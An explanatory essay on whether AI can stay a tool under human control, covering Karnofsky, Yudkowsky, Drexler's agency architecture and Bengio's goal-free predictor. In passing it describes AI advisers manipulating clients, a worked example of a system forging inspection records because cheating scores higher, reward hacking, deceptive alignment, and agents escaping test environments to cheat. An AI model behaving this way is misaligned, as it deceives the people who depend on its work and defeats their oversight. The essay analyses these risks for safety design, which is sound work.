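# Using AI as a tool for tasks humans cannot do: human institutions, engineering effort and reusable designs

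## Tools, agents and tasks beyond human ability

Writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often divide AI systems into tools and agents. A tool produces an answer, a plan or a product, which people then use or discard. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. When the distinction became popular in the early 2010s, it mostly concerned hypothetical systems. It now matters in practice, because AI systems do work that no person could do unaided, and people have to decide how far to let these systems act as well as produce answers.

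### Showing a plan and carrying it out

The usual starting point is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the danger of machines far smarter than people. The institute assumed that such machines would be agents, but Karnofsky thought ordinary software suggested otherwise. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it.

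In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, its likely intermediate effects, and which other actions score well, while an agent executes A. Karnofsky believed that programmers could nearly always choose which kind to build, because most modern software calculates what to do separately from doing it. Watson, IBM's quiz program, spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

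A tool in this sense differs from an "oracle", which in most discussions is a machine with its own goals that its makers have confined and allow only to answer questions. An oracle might have a reason to mislead people. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, because it has no goal that a misleading answer would serve, though it may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first.

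He had already answered the objection that good scoring needs fresh data and that collecting data is an action. He replied that a tool takes D as fixed, and if more data would help, the program can suggest what to collect and why. He added that people might later let the program skip some of these reviews, one domain at a time, once experience showed that the steps worked. Coding assistants have since developed in much the same way.

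### Cases near the line

Google Maps is a harder case than it looks, because countless drivers act on its directions and this changes the traffic. The essayist Gwern points this out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and mentions Braess's paradox, in which an extra route makes everyone's journey slower. In the standard illustration, 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a route planner shows them an instant short cut from the end of the first route's narrow road to the start of the second's. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, so every driver does better by using both. All 4,000 do so, and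 everyone needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who goes back to either old route needs 85.

By Karnofsky's test, the route planner is still a tool because any driver may refuse its advice. But no driver gains by refusing, and nobody chose the traffic jam. We can use the test to determine who carries out a single action, but not who shapes the result when thousands of people take advice from the same source.

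In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, described a different difficulty with systems that only answer questions. Such a system must choose how to summarise its reasoning for the user. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the true answer is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences, so the program needs a standard for selecting a shorter explanation. If the standard is that the user should end up with accurate beliefs, the program can meet it with a self-fulfilling prophecy. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient is certain to die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast true at no cost. If the standard is instead that the outcome should be good,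 the program may choose a falsehood that leads the user to do what the program scores as best.

How worrying this is depends on how the system chooses its words. A map display does not choose between phrasings by predicting how the driver would respond to each. A chatbot comes closer to Yudkowsky's case if its makers trained it on people's ratings of its answers, because that training rewards whatever wording pleases the raters. A system that selects its answers for their effect on the reader is in practice acting through the reader, so it is misleading to call it a tool just because it only prints text.

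A coding agent is a program that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests the results on a programmer's behalf. Many coding agents ask permission before each step, so in principle each step is only a suggestion until the user approves it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and a coding agent built on it, reported in its August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of these requests. A rate this high shows how easily approval could become a habit. It does not prove that people have stopped reading the requests, since most probably concern safe and routine commands, and Anthropic was making a case for dropping the prompts.

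People may have a formal right to approve a decision without having effective control over it, meaning oversight that would catch a bad decision and change it. Approving every step is not the only way to get such control. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let Claude Code run for long stretches but interrupt it more often during complex work. It seems most accurate to class the program as an agent whether or not it asks for approval first, and to judge the quality of the supervision separately.

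### How a task can exceed people

Tasks can be beyond human ability in several ways. Some are too large for one person. Anyone competent could do any page of the work, but no one could finish all of it in a lifetime. AI has advantages here, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes to its running on digital computers. A language model can take in several books in seconds, and its operators can make exact copies of it, including its memory, and run them side by side. One of the paper's examples is the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

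Other tasks happen too fast for people to follow. Trading programs place orders within microseconds, and a car's stability control corrects a skid without the driver's approval. Yudkowsky used both examples to show that much software already acts without human permission. People can often understand one of these decisions afterwards, but they can't approve it beforehand. Any control they have must come from limits they set in advance and records they read later.

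Some tasks are too hard for people to work out. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that outputs a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. A person could not tell from reading the sequence whether the protein folds as predicted. Extra staff would solve the problem if the task were only too large, but they might not help here.

People often move the boundaries between these situations, though. For example, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position of the Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a computer method that solves any position in at most 20. As Yudkowsky observed, an unaided human brain cannot find these solutions. Several computer scientists found them by doing the mathematics, writing programs and running them on a cluster of machines, without ever having to see the solutions in their own heads. This turned a problem that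 was too hard for them into one that was only large. Yudkowsky used the example to show how much original research a planning machine would need to do, but it also shows that an organised group, even a loose one spread over decades, can do what none of its members can do alone.

### Strength that belongs to a system

The computer scientist Boaz Barak used weightlifting to make a similar point in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but when he drives a forklift he is stronger than she is. If strength means what someone can get done, it makes sense to ascribe it to the person and machine together, and Barak suggested thinking about intelligence in the same way.

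Barak's candidate for the forklift was the GPT type of language model. Its developers use most of their computing power to train it to continue a sequence, such as a text, from its beginning. A great many problems fit that form. For instance, someone could give a future model a year's physics papers and have it predict the next one. On this view, such a model could become extremely intelligent and still be a general problem-solver without goals of its own, rather than an agent. An AI agent could use the forklift just as a person could, and Barak expected people to build such agents. He inferred that if most of an agent's intelligence comes from a forklift that many others can also use, a world of many competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominant agent. He said the world with many agents might be no safer.

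Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, objected in the discussion under Barak's essay. He agreed that there is no logical link between intelligence and agency, but argued that training a system on varied and difficult tasks produces both in practice. He added that a pure predictor is easy to convert into an agent and that competition pushes people to do so. Barak answered that even in a converted system the predictor would account for 99.9% of the computation, with only a thin layer of adaptation on top.

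That figure does not hold for every model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a 2026 announcement from a maker of coding software, describes a coding agent whose later training used more computing power than the original training of the underlying model. The later training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a general shift of this kind. It also argues that reinforcement learning yields far less information per unit of computation than the original training does, so the predictor may still supply more of the knowledge than its share of the computing power suggests. Barak's way of measuring ability still works, since a person with a forklift is strong however the forklift was made. But his claim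 that the machine's intelligence comes almost entirely from a part without agency now looks less certain.

If people are measured together with their machines, the human standard rises as technology improves. Genewein and colleagues noticed this problem when they tried to define superintelligence, so they fixed the technology at its 2010 level. By their definition, a superintelligence must at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with that technology. This sets the standard at a large organisation, which would be much harder to beat than a lone genius.

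### Who decides, and within what

By late 2026, many AI tools work for long stretches without human direction. Anthropic (2026) found in its June study of economic use that most use of Claude in mid-2025 was conversational, but that a year later sessions increasingly consisted of long-running tasks for agents. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a chat, but only one human prompt with the company's coding agent. In some fields, the results go beyond what experts had achieved. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They also list the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, with a draft repair for each.

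People still take part in such work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took around ten actions per prompt. An AI model estimated the shares of decisions from the transcripts, and the study left out sessions with no person taking part, which make up a substantial part of the total.

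Human agency is people's power to set the ends, to choose among real alternatives, and to stop or revise what is being done. The drivers in the traffic jam could set their own ends but had little power to choose among real alternatives.

Those who hope to preserve human agency usually rely on a framework, a set of roles, limits, checks and approvals that people design for AI systems to work within. Frameworks suit bounded tasks, which have a defined result, a budget and an end. "Convert this program within two weeks and stop when the tests pass" is a bounded task, while "Keep our software ahead of the competition" is an open-ended goal. A framework also needs a specification, which states exactly what a result must satisfy, and a checker, which is any person, program or procedure that tests the result against it. For a single scrambled Rubik's Cube, the specification is a list of at most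 20 moves that solves it, and a child can check the result by turning the faces. The claim that every position has such a solution covers some 43 quintillion positions, so another program has to do the checking, and people need grounds for trusting that program too.

Researchers disagree about whether people can use frameworks of this kind to stay in charge of AI while it does work they could not do themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks they can, because human institutions have long organised work that no member could do alone. Other researchers would remove the AI's goals and keep only a predictor, a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Gwern expects agents to beat tools on both cost and ability, whatever the designers of tools intend. In 2012 Karnofsky replied to a version of this argument, that people racing for power would build agents anyway, by saying that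 the remedy would be security measures to stop them. Other critics say that good frameworks take more human engineering than anyone will supply. The answer to them is that people need to solve a design only once, and can then copy it with little effort.

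## The case for using AI inside human institutions

Eric Drexler treats intelligence as a resource that people can use. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed picturing advanced AI as a growing range of services, such as translating a book, driving a car or designing a spacecraft. At the end point, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, AI systems could do any task a client wants or develop new systems to do it. Drexler saw little practical reason to build a general-purpose superintelligent agent, because these services could together do whatever the agent could.

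Drexler has since developed this into an account of how people could run projects beyond human ability. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) draws together two years of his essays, and he produced it in roughly the way he recommends. Claude identified and summarised the core of the series, then he steered the revisions and edited the result.

### The argument in five steps

1. AI systems get their abilities from training and development. They don't need a self with drives of its own.
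2. Large undertakings divide into bounded tasks.
3. A bounded task gives the system performing it no reason to seek power or secure its own survival.
4. Institutions already get reliable work from people whose private aims they do not control.
5. So very capable AI systems can fill every working role in an institution while people choose the ends.

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, traces our intuitions about intelligence to evolution, which produced every intelligence we had known. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, whereas developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks, and the training objective does not include a model's own survival. In Drexler's view, a model can therefore reason brilliantly about self-preservation without being organised around it, though he concedes that his title drops important qualifiers. AI research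 consists of separate tasks, such as designing chips and finding better training methods, and AI can take these over one by one, so rapid progress does not require a machine that rewrites itself.

Nate Soares, a researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks drives are harder to leave out. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he argues that a machine able to complete long, difficult projects will also tend to "want" things, in the sense that its behaviour keeps steering towards some outcome. One participant in the discussion objected that people can make plans for destroying the world without wanting to do it. Another replied that the question was whether anything could make such plans without wanting anything at all. Drexler's argument is compatible with much of this. A system that buys equipment for a factory has to keep trying when one supplier turns it down,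 but his argument only requires that it stop once the equipment arrives.

Drexler's evidence that work divides into tasks comes mostly from existing organisations. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations share little knowledge, so different people learn them in parallel and a company coordinates the results. He also describes a 2017 translation system in which a managing component passed sentence fragments to a few of its thousands of small networks. The networks had similar designs, but each specialised during training. Later papers also favour specialisation. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject general intelligence as a goal for the field. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) likens trying to make one model good at everything to having a general practitioner perform brain surgery.

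In practice, though, developers have mostly built on foundation models, which they train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, by a reader who still agrees with much of the 2019 report, criticizes the report for neglecting foundation models. The reader had come away from the report picturing a separate model trained from scratch for every task in the economy. In a later essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler explained that he is dividing up roles, and that a single very capable model could in principle fill all of them.

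This preserves the premise but weakens one of his earlier arguments for safety. In 2019 he reasoned that optimising a system for one task strips away its other abilities, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. A general model that someone has adapted to buy factory equipment may still be able to write malicious software, so people must limit it through the access, money and time they give it.

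Drexler's premise about power and survival is a response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that agents with very different goals would tend to want the same means, such as survival, greater intelligence and more resources. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler uses the second idea to limit the first. If a superintelligent system can have any goal, its goal can be to translate one sentence, and owning a power station would not help with that.

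A space agency can send a spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody there understands the whole mission and the staff have ambitions of their own. Drexler attributes this success to authority, delegation, accountability and review, none of which requires control over what employees privately want. He thinks AI systems could be steadier and easier to observe than people in the same roles.

But the independence of employees also restrains institutions. *Liberty by Design* points out that organisations often avoid illegal acts because their staff might refuse to take part or might alert the public. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under direct orders, which limits what a commander can do. A fully automated institution has no staff to refuse orders or alert the public, so it may carry out its leaders' wishes more faithfully than any human workforce would, which is dangerous if those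 leaders want to do harm. Designers could have the monitoring systems report crimes to an outside authority, but criminal leaders are unlikely to ask for this, so someone else would have to require it.

### The agency architecture

Drexler calls his arrangement an agency architecture, with "agency" meaning an organisation, as in "space agency". *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) describes it as a cycle. Several AI models compete to propose plans and criticise one another's. People choose a plan, with help from AI advisers that compete to find problems and explain the options. Specialised AI agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Other AI systems monitor spending, progress and compliance with the law, and report to people, who then revise the plan. Drexler adds that these opposing roles would make it hard for the systems to collude.

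So his proposal still includes agents, which carry out the plan through bounded tasks. The systems that plan and advise are tools, because people can discard these systems' output.

An adviser could still influence a decision by manipulating the person who makes it. Suppose a plan would produce results worth V, and the client accepts it with probability a. If developers reward the adviser for the expected result, a × V, it can raise its score by flattering the client or leaving out bad news, since either increases a. Drexler proposes that developers instead optimise advice for V, the value of the results if the client accepts, so that the adviser gains nothing from persuasion. This answers part of Yudkowsky's worry about programs that choose their words for the effect on the listener. It does not help if developers compete for popularity, and Drexler expects that many will produce advice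 that appeals to people but harms them, much as news outlets chase stories that spread.

### A vaccine plant from brief to operation

Drexler says this architecture suits building a factory and developing a drug, because both need many skills over a long period. A vaccine plant involves some of both kinds of work. The example below uses invented people and figures to illustrate his account of how AI systems would handle engineering design.

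A health minister wants her country to make its own vaccines. An AI system asks her about whatever she has left vague, such as whether the plant should supply only her country and whether part of it should stand idle, ready for an epidemic. A short brief shows her the rough cost of each possible answer. She decides on 40 million doses a year, some idle capacity, a spending limit of $500 million and a deadline of three years.

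Another system turns the brief into a specification with exact figures for weekly output, sterility, storage temperatures and waste. The ministry's chief engineer sees each requirement next to the sentence in the brief it came from, and a separate list of requirements the system added. He deletes one of the added requirements, sets a limit on water use and signs the specification.

Several planning models now work separately. Each one proposes a site and layout, simulates the plant, scores it against the specification and tries again, drawing on a library of earlier designs. Other models look for flaws. Together, the models consider 400 designs and show people only three, so whoever sets the rules for the shortlist has great influence. If the rules favour a single score, the three designs may be nearly identical. Drexler suggests offering people options with different combinations of costs,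 benefits and risks, and letting them weigh these.

The project's board sees three plans:

| Plan | Cost | Time to open | Main attraction or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single plant, fast | $460 million | 22 months | Depends on one maker of filters |
| Single plant, cheap | $380 million | 34 months | Little slack before the deadline |
| Two small plants | $490 million | 30 months | One flood cannot stop both |

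The board also sees the critics' objections and where its advisers disagree. It can pick a plan, ask for others or drop the project, and it picks the fast one. The drug regulator and the local planning authority then decide whether to grant permits. They see the safety evidence and can have their own AI systems examine it. Drexler notes that law and regulation typically require human oversight in biomedical research, so he counts that oversight as part of the task.

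Next, each task goes to a separate AI system. One has up to $12 million to buy steel tanks, which must be on site by June. Another writes the software that controls the valves, perhaps with a proof that the code meets its specification. Drexler expects such proofs to become common. Nobody approves individual orders or lines of code, but at each milestone the project director reviews the inspection results and spending and decides whether to release the next part of the budget.

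In the ninth month, a monitoring system that had no part in the planning or the building finds that the filter maker is running five months late. The board sees the evidence and two options, which are to wait or to spend $6 million on different filters and repeat some safety tests. It decides to switch. The planning systems finished their task months ago, so no machine argues for keeping the old plan.

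Once the plant opens, software adjusts temperatures and flows faster than any operator could. A quality officer sees the test results for each batch and decides whether to release it. In *The Platform*, Drexler uses "adaptation" for the stage after deployment, when people change a system based on their experience with it. Here, the minister receives a report every two years on what the plant has cost, what it has supplied and which diseases have changed. She then decides whether to expand, convert or close the plant.

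### What people keep

This framework preserves human agency in the sense that people with authority set the goals, choose among plans that differ in ways they care about, and can stop or revise the work at known points without resistance from the systems doing it. They don't approve every step, and no one person has to understand the whole plant. The framework doesn't give the public a say, since in the example a minister, a board and some officials hold all the power. Any wider control must come from elections, courts and the press.

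People's ability to stop and revise depends mostly on the premise that bounded tasks give AI systems no reason to seek power. Their ability to choose depends on the comparison with human institutions, because people choose well only if their advisers and monitors tell them the truth. The absence of drives matters less than it might seem, because Drexler wants the architecture to work even when nobody trusts the individual systems. Drives in one system should not be fatal, though they would put much more strain on the checks.

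The case also depends on leaders continuing to make the decisions they make now. Drexler expects AI to take over fast tactical choices, such as guiding missiles and trading shares, because whoever waits for a human will lose. He thinks leaders will keep strategic choices, where quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders lose little by choosing for themselves. He writes that a leader short of time could scan the menu and make a quick gut choice. That leader would have a formal right to choose but little effective control, since a gut choice would not catch an error that all the options shared. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its requests, and a board that sees only well-made plans could easily form a similar habit.

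### Whether a bounded task can reward cutting corners

A task can be narrow without being bounded. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. Chess is a narrow subject, but "best possible" sets no limit on effort. A bounded version of the task would be to find a good move within two minutes on one computer.

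In the *Framework*, Drexler writes that optimisation for bounded tasks means minimising the use of resources. A reader commenting on *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his work, called this flatly false, because a salesman may want to sell as many goods as possible. The 2019 report makes a more careful claim, that optimisation reduces risk when the objective has limits in space, time and scope, and when the system's score falls with the resources it uses and the side effects it causes. Selling as many goods as possible doesn't meet these conditions, but ordering tanks by June for at most $12 million does, provided that someone has identified the side effects.

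Even then, the system may score highest by cheating. Suppose it earns 100 points if the plant's cold store passes inspection and loses points for the resources it uses. Doing the job properly uses 30 points' worth of resources and passes 95% of the time, so it earns 95 − 30 = 65 points on average. Forging the temperature records uses 1 point's worth and succeeds unless an inspector notices. If inspectors catch a share p of forgeries, forging earns an average of 100(1 − p) − 1 points, which is more than 65 whenever p is below 0.34. An inspection that catches a quarter of forgeries is therefore too weak. If the system also lost 240 points when caught, inspectors would only need to catch more than one in ten.

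This assumes that developers have trained the system to score as highly as it can, and that nothing else in its training makes it honest. But the system can cheat without a long-term plan or a goal of surviving. The bounds limit the damage it can do without making it do the job properly. A tight budget can even make things worse, because forging a result takes few resources. The framework relies on its checkers to catch this kind of failure.

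Even a bounded task gives a system some reason to avoid interference. A system with three years to build a plant will fail if someone switches it off in the second year. In 2019 Drexler's claim allowed for this, because he said only that pursuing longer-term aims would bring no net benefit in a task of limited scope and duration. By 2026 he was saying without qualification that bounded tasks do not give rise to such aims. The earlier claim is easier to defend, and it favours dividing a three-year project into assignments that last days or weeks. *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), an early review of the report, noted that his main example of a narrow goal was machine translation. That is about the easiest case, because a translation takes seconds and affects only a text, while building a plant means dealing with suppliers, workers and officials for years.

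### Whether bounded tasks add up to an open-ended one

Drexler argues that even drawing up a grand plan is a bounded task. A model might propose a scheme that would take decades and vast resources, but its task ends once the plan is written, and people will discard most such plans. The argument is convincing for planning, but carrying out a plan takes a long chain of tasks, which may continue indefinitely even though each task ends.

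Imagine that the vaccine plant's managers ask an AI system every quarter to find a way to raise output by 3%. Each request has a clear result, a budget and an end. After ten years, 40 increases of 3% have multiplied the plant's output by about 3.26, although nobody decided to triple it. The minister would see this growth in her review every two years. If she let a system renew the requests automatically whenever the last one succeeded, the plant would in effect have an open-ended goal.

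Drexler discusses something close to this as "tropisms", a biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. Useful AI systems tend to avoid being scrapped, and they acquire resources by providing services that people value. Competition improves the technology around them. The whole economy therefore drifts towards survival, growth and greater capability, which Bostrom expected a powerful agent to seek. Drexler insists that this does not give the economy a will. He seems right, but such a drift can still leave people with fewer choices, as the drivers in the traffic jam found. He also accepts that no sharp line separates agents from other systems, and calls for more study of how linked services might start to behave like an agent.

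A series of bounded tasks stays bounded as long as people make a fresh decision to issue each one and have a real option to stop. When there are thousands of tasks a day, these decisions take a lot of work, and people will want to automate them.

The open-ended goal can also belong to the client. Drexler wrote in 2019 that organisations or AI agents using AI services might well pursue power and resources even if the services did not. He imagined a system with access to the internet and other AI services, and with the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a share price falling, then crash a power grid. Some of the services it used, such as writing an article or modelling an electricity network, could still be bounded.

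The *Book Review* of the report on the blog Slate Star Codex relays a related worry that AI may strengthen whatever in society is easiest to measure, because "maximise clicks to this site" is an objective target while "provide real value to users" is vague. For example, the number of doses a vaccine plant makes is much easier to specify than public trust in the vaccine, so a ministry could fall behind on building trust even if every AI system met its target.

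### What Drexler concedes and leaves out

A footnote in the *Framework* lists the remaining risks. They include reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers intended, and deceptive alignment, in which it behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. Models may also fail in conditions unlike their training, and people may misuse them. Drexler describes these as engineering and governance problems and denies that they follow inevitably from capability. That may be true, but they could still be hard to solve. The forged temperature records are an engineering problem too, and the framework fails if inspectors miss too many of them.

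He does not expect well-behaved AI to be enough, because the people who deploy it may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious. The 2019 report also warned that AI services would make self-directed general agents easier to build, and that someone would probably build them unless others prevented it. According to the Slate Star Codex review, he hopes that people will by then have superintelligent services to help them detect and contain such agents.

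*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* is by an admirer who has read him for more than a decade, but it lists important questions on which he says little. One is when people would want agents even if they had powerful alternatives. Many already do. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses in which 99% were exploring or developing AI agents. Some of those agents would no doubt fit Drexler's architecture as executors of bounded tasks, so the figure does not refute him, but it suggests strong demand. Other questions on the list are how much power will go to the few companies that can afford the largest models, how a world full of such capabilities might go badly wrong, and which actions now would make a difference.

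In his essay on open agencies, Drexler writes that safety requires people to deploy systems that together make catastrophically dangerous goals impossible to achieve. He thinks this can be done without a dominant AI agent, but it may require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve.

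## The case for a predictor without goals

Drexler relies on checks to contain untrusted AI systems, whereas Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would rather change the systems themselves. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI, a model that would estimate what is true and have no goals of its own.

Bengio wrote *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments to cheat on their tasks. He blames such behaviour on the way developers train today's models. They first train a model to imitate human writing. People wrote those texts while pursuing goals, so the model picks up goals too, including self-preservation. Developers then use reinforcement learning, partly based on ratings from people, whom the model can flatter or deceive. Bengio thinks security and regulation matter,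 but he expects the behaviour to get worse as models improve unless developers train them differently.

This is a problem for a framework because its checkers are often AI models too. If training had rewarded the vaccine plant's monitoring system for pleasing the board, the system might never have reported that the filters were late.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that an AI system needs both capability and intention to do deliberate harm. Capability will probably keep growing, so he wants to remove the intention. He draws an analogy to the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens. A very good simulator of those laws would be trustworthy because it would have no preference either. Bengio wants a training method that makes goals unlikely to arise, whereas the makers of an oracle would confine a machine that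 already has them.

### From source texts to an answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the full design. Developers first convert every source into true statements. They record direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim that someone made, with its source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The claim is false, but it is true that the society made it in 2025.

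Suppose the vaccine plant's chief engineer asks whether a new make of filter will last a year. (The filter and all its figures are invented.) The data include the maker's brochure and a customer's online complaint, both entered as claims, and a laboratory's measurements, entered as facts.

The predictor then estimates P(y | x, D), the probability that a statement y is true given the context x of the question and the training data D. Its target is the Bayesian posterior. Calculating this would mean starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world, giving simpler ones more weight, then reweighting each by how well it accounts for the data. No computer can do this exactly, so a neural network approximates it.

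A network trained only on the records might learn what people say about filters without learning anything about the filters themselves. The design therefore includes a second component, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved facts that would account for a record. When the record is a claim, one of these must be that the claim is true. The maker may have written in the brochure that the filter lasts because that is true, or because the maker wants to sell it, and the predictor has to estimate how likely each explanation is.

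For the engineer's question, the Explainer proposes that repeated heating weakens the seal. The predictor gives this a probability of 30%. It estimates that the filter has a 20% chance of lasting a year if the seal weakens and a 90% chance if it does not. The filter's overall chance of lasting a year is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 69%. The engineer can see the reasoning about the seal as well as the number. A fuller calculation would average over several sets of proposed facts.

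The answer may still be wrong if the data are poor or the network approximates badly. Bengio and colleagues call the answer honest in the sense that it depends on the data and the starting assumptions, not on what the engineer will do after reading it.

### Training that ignores the effects of an answer

This kind of honesty depends on a property that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Developers score the predictor only on how well it accounts for a fixed set of data. They may not reward, penalise or select a version because of what happens after people use its answers. This rules out choosing the version whose forecasts came true most often in use, since a forecaster can improve its record by influencing events. Bengio would also exclude training on imagined future errors, which could reward the same influence. If the filter later fails, developers can add the failure to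 the data for a new training run.

A company selling such a predictor would find this rule hard to follow, because it would want to drop versions that customers disliked, and customers' reactions are effects of the predictor's answers.

The formal definition starts with two futures that are equally likely under the starting assumptions, such as a coin landing heads or tails next year. Training counts as having a preference between them if swapping their labels would change how it treats a predictor. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the direction. A predictor that treats up and down alike cannot keep steering the number to +5, because it would have to push it equally towards −5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a predictor could still steer the number to zero, which stays in the same place when up and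 down are swapped.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers, which matters in Yudkowsky's example of the patient who hears that he will die. Suppose he has a 95% chance of dying if the system forecasts 95%, because he despairs, and a 10% chance if it forecasts 10%. Either forecast would be accurate once he heard it, so the system cannot choose between them by accuracy. The design leaves this choice to the scaffold, the ordinary program code that calls an AI model and handles its outputs. The scaffold could follow a written rule to prefer the forecast that leads to less harm. This still steers the patient, but through a rule that an auditor can read and change.

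### When the system withholds an answer

The scaffold also applies a guardrail. People first specify a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The scaffold then compares the log-odds of H in the two cases, where the log-odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more, the scaffold returns "no prediction". With α = 0.69, it withholds any answer that would at least double the odds of H.

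In the filter example, let H be the event that contaminated vaccine seriously injures patients. The predictor assigns H a probability of 0.1% if the system gives no answer and 0.3% if it releases the 69% figure, because the board may think 69% is good enough and order the filters. Releasing the figure would roughly triple the odds of harm, raising the log-odds by 1.1, so the system withholds it and the engineer has to test the filters some other way.

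The rule works best when silence leads to inaction. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where silence is itself risky need separate analysis. Small risks can also add up. An answer that raises the odds of harm by 5% would pass, but 15 such answers in a row would more than double them. The safety argument therefore has to assume, even for a perfect predictor, that this guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable. The paper suggests a risk budget for the whole series of answers but leaves the details to later work.

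When the system needs to search a database or run a program, the scaffold does so under written rules. The predictor remains a tool even if the scaffold makes the whole system an agent.

### The safety theorem

Training involves chance, so it might accidentally produce a predictor that underestimates harm in just the way some dangerous plan requires. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than an agreed limit, compared with never answering at all. Their theorem says that, at every step of training,

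probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Suppose we divide all possible predictors into groups with similar training scores. In each group, some share would be dangerous if chance alone, before any training, had produced the predictors. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The proof only adds up the groups, so the hard part is to show that C and R are small.

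Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. Their example is a predictor used as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them, which is 10,000 errors in the same direction. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for causing harm, so only an accidental correlation could favour the dangerous predictors.

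The tiny number depends on the errors being independent, which the theorem does not assume and the paper uses only as an illustration. One blind spot could cause all 10,000 errors. For example, a predictor that underrated the danger of flattering lonely people would make the same mistake with every such user. If one predictor in 1,000 had that blind spot, R would be at least 0.001. The paper acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training score.

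Bengio's comparison with the game of Go shows why C matters so much. If only one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, a random player has a 10^−200 chance of playing well throughout. Computers still play Go extremely well because their training rewards winning. Rarity gives little protection once training rewards the rare behavior, which is a good reason to take consequence invariance seriously. But nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

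### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, questions written to fool the system, and groups of predictors that interact. It also defines harm relative to the ideal posterior, so if the data contain no evidence that a filter leaks a poison, a predictor that approves the filter still counts as safe. The paper leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor for later work.

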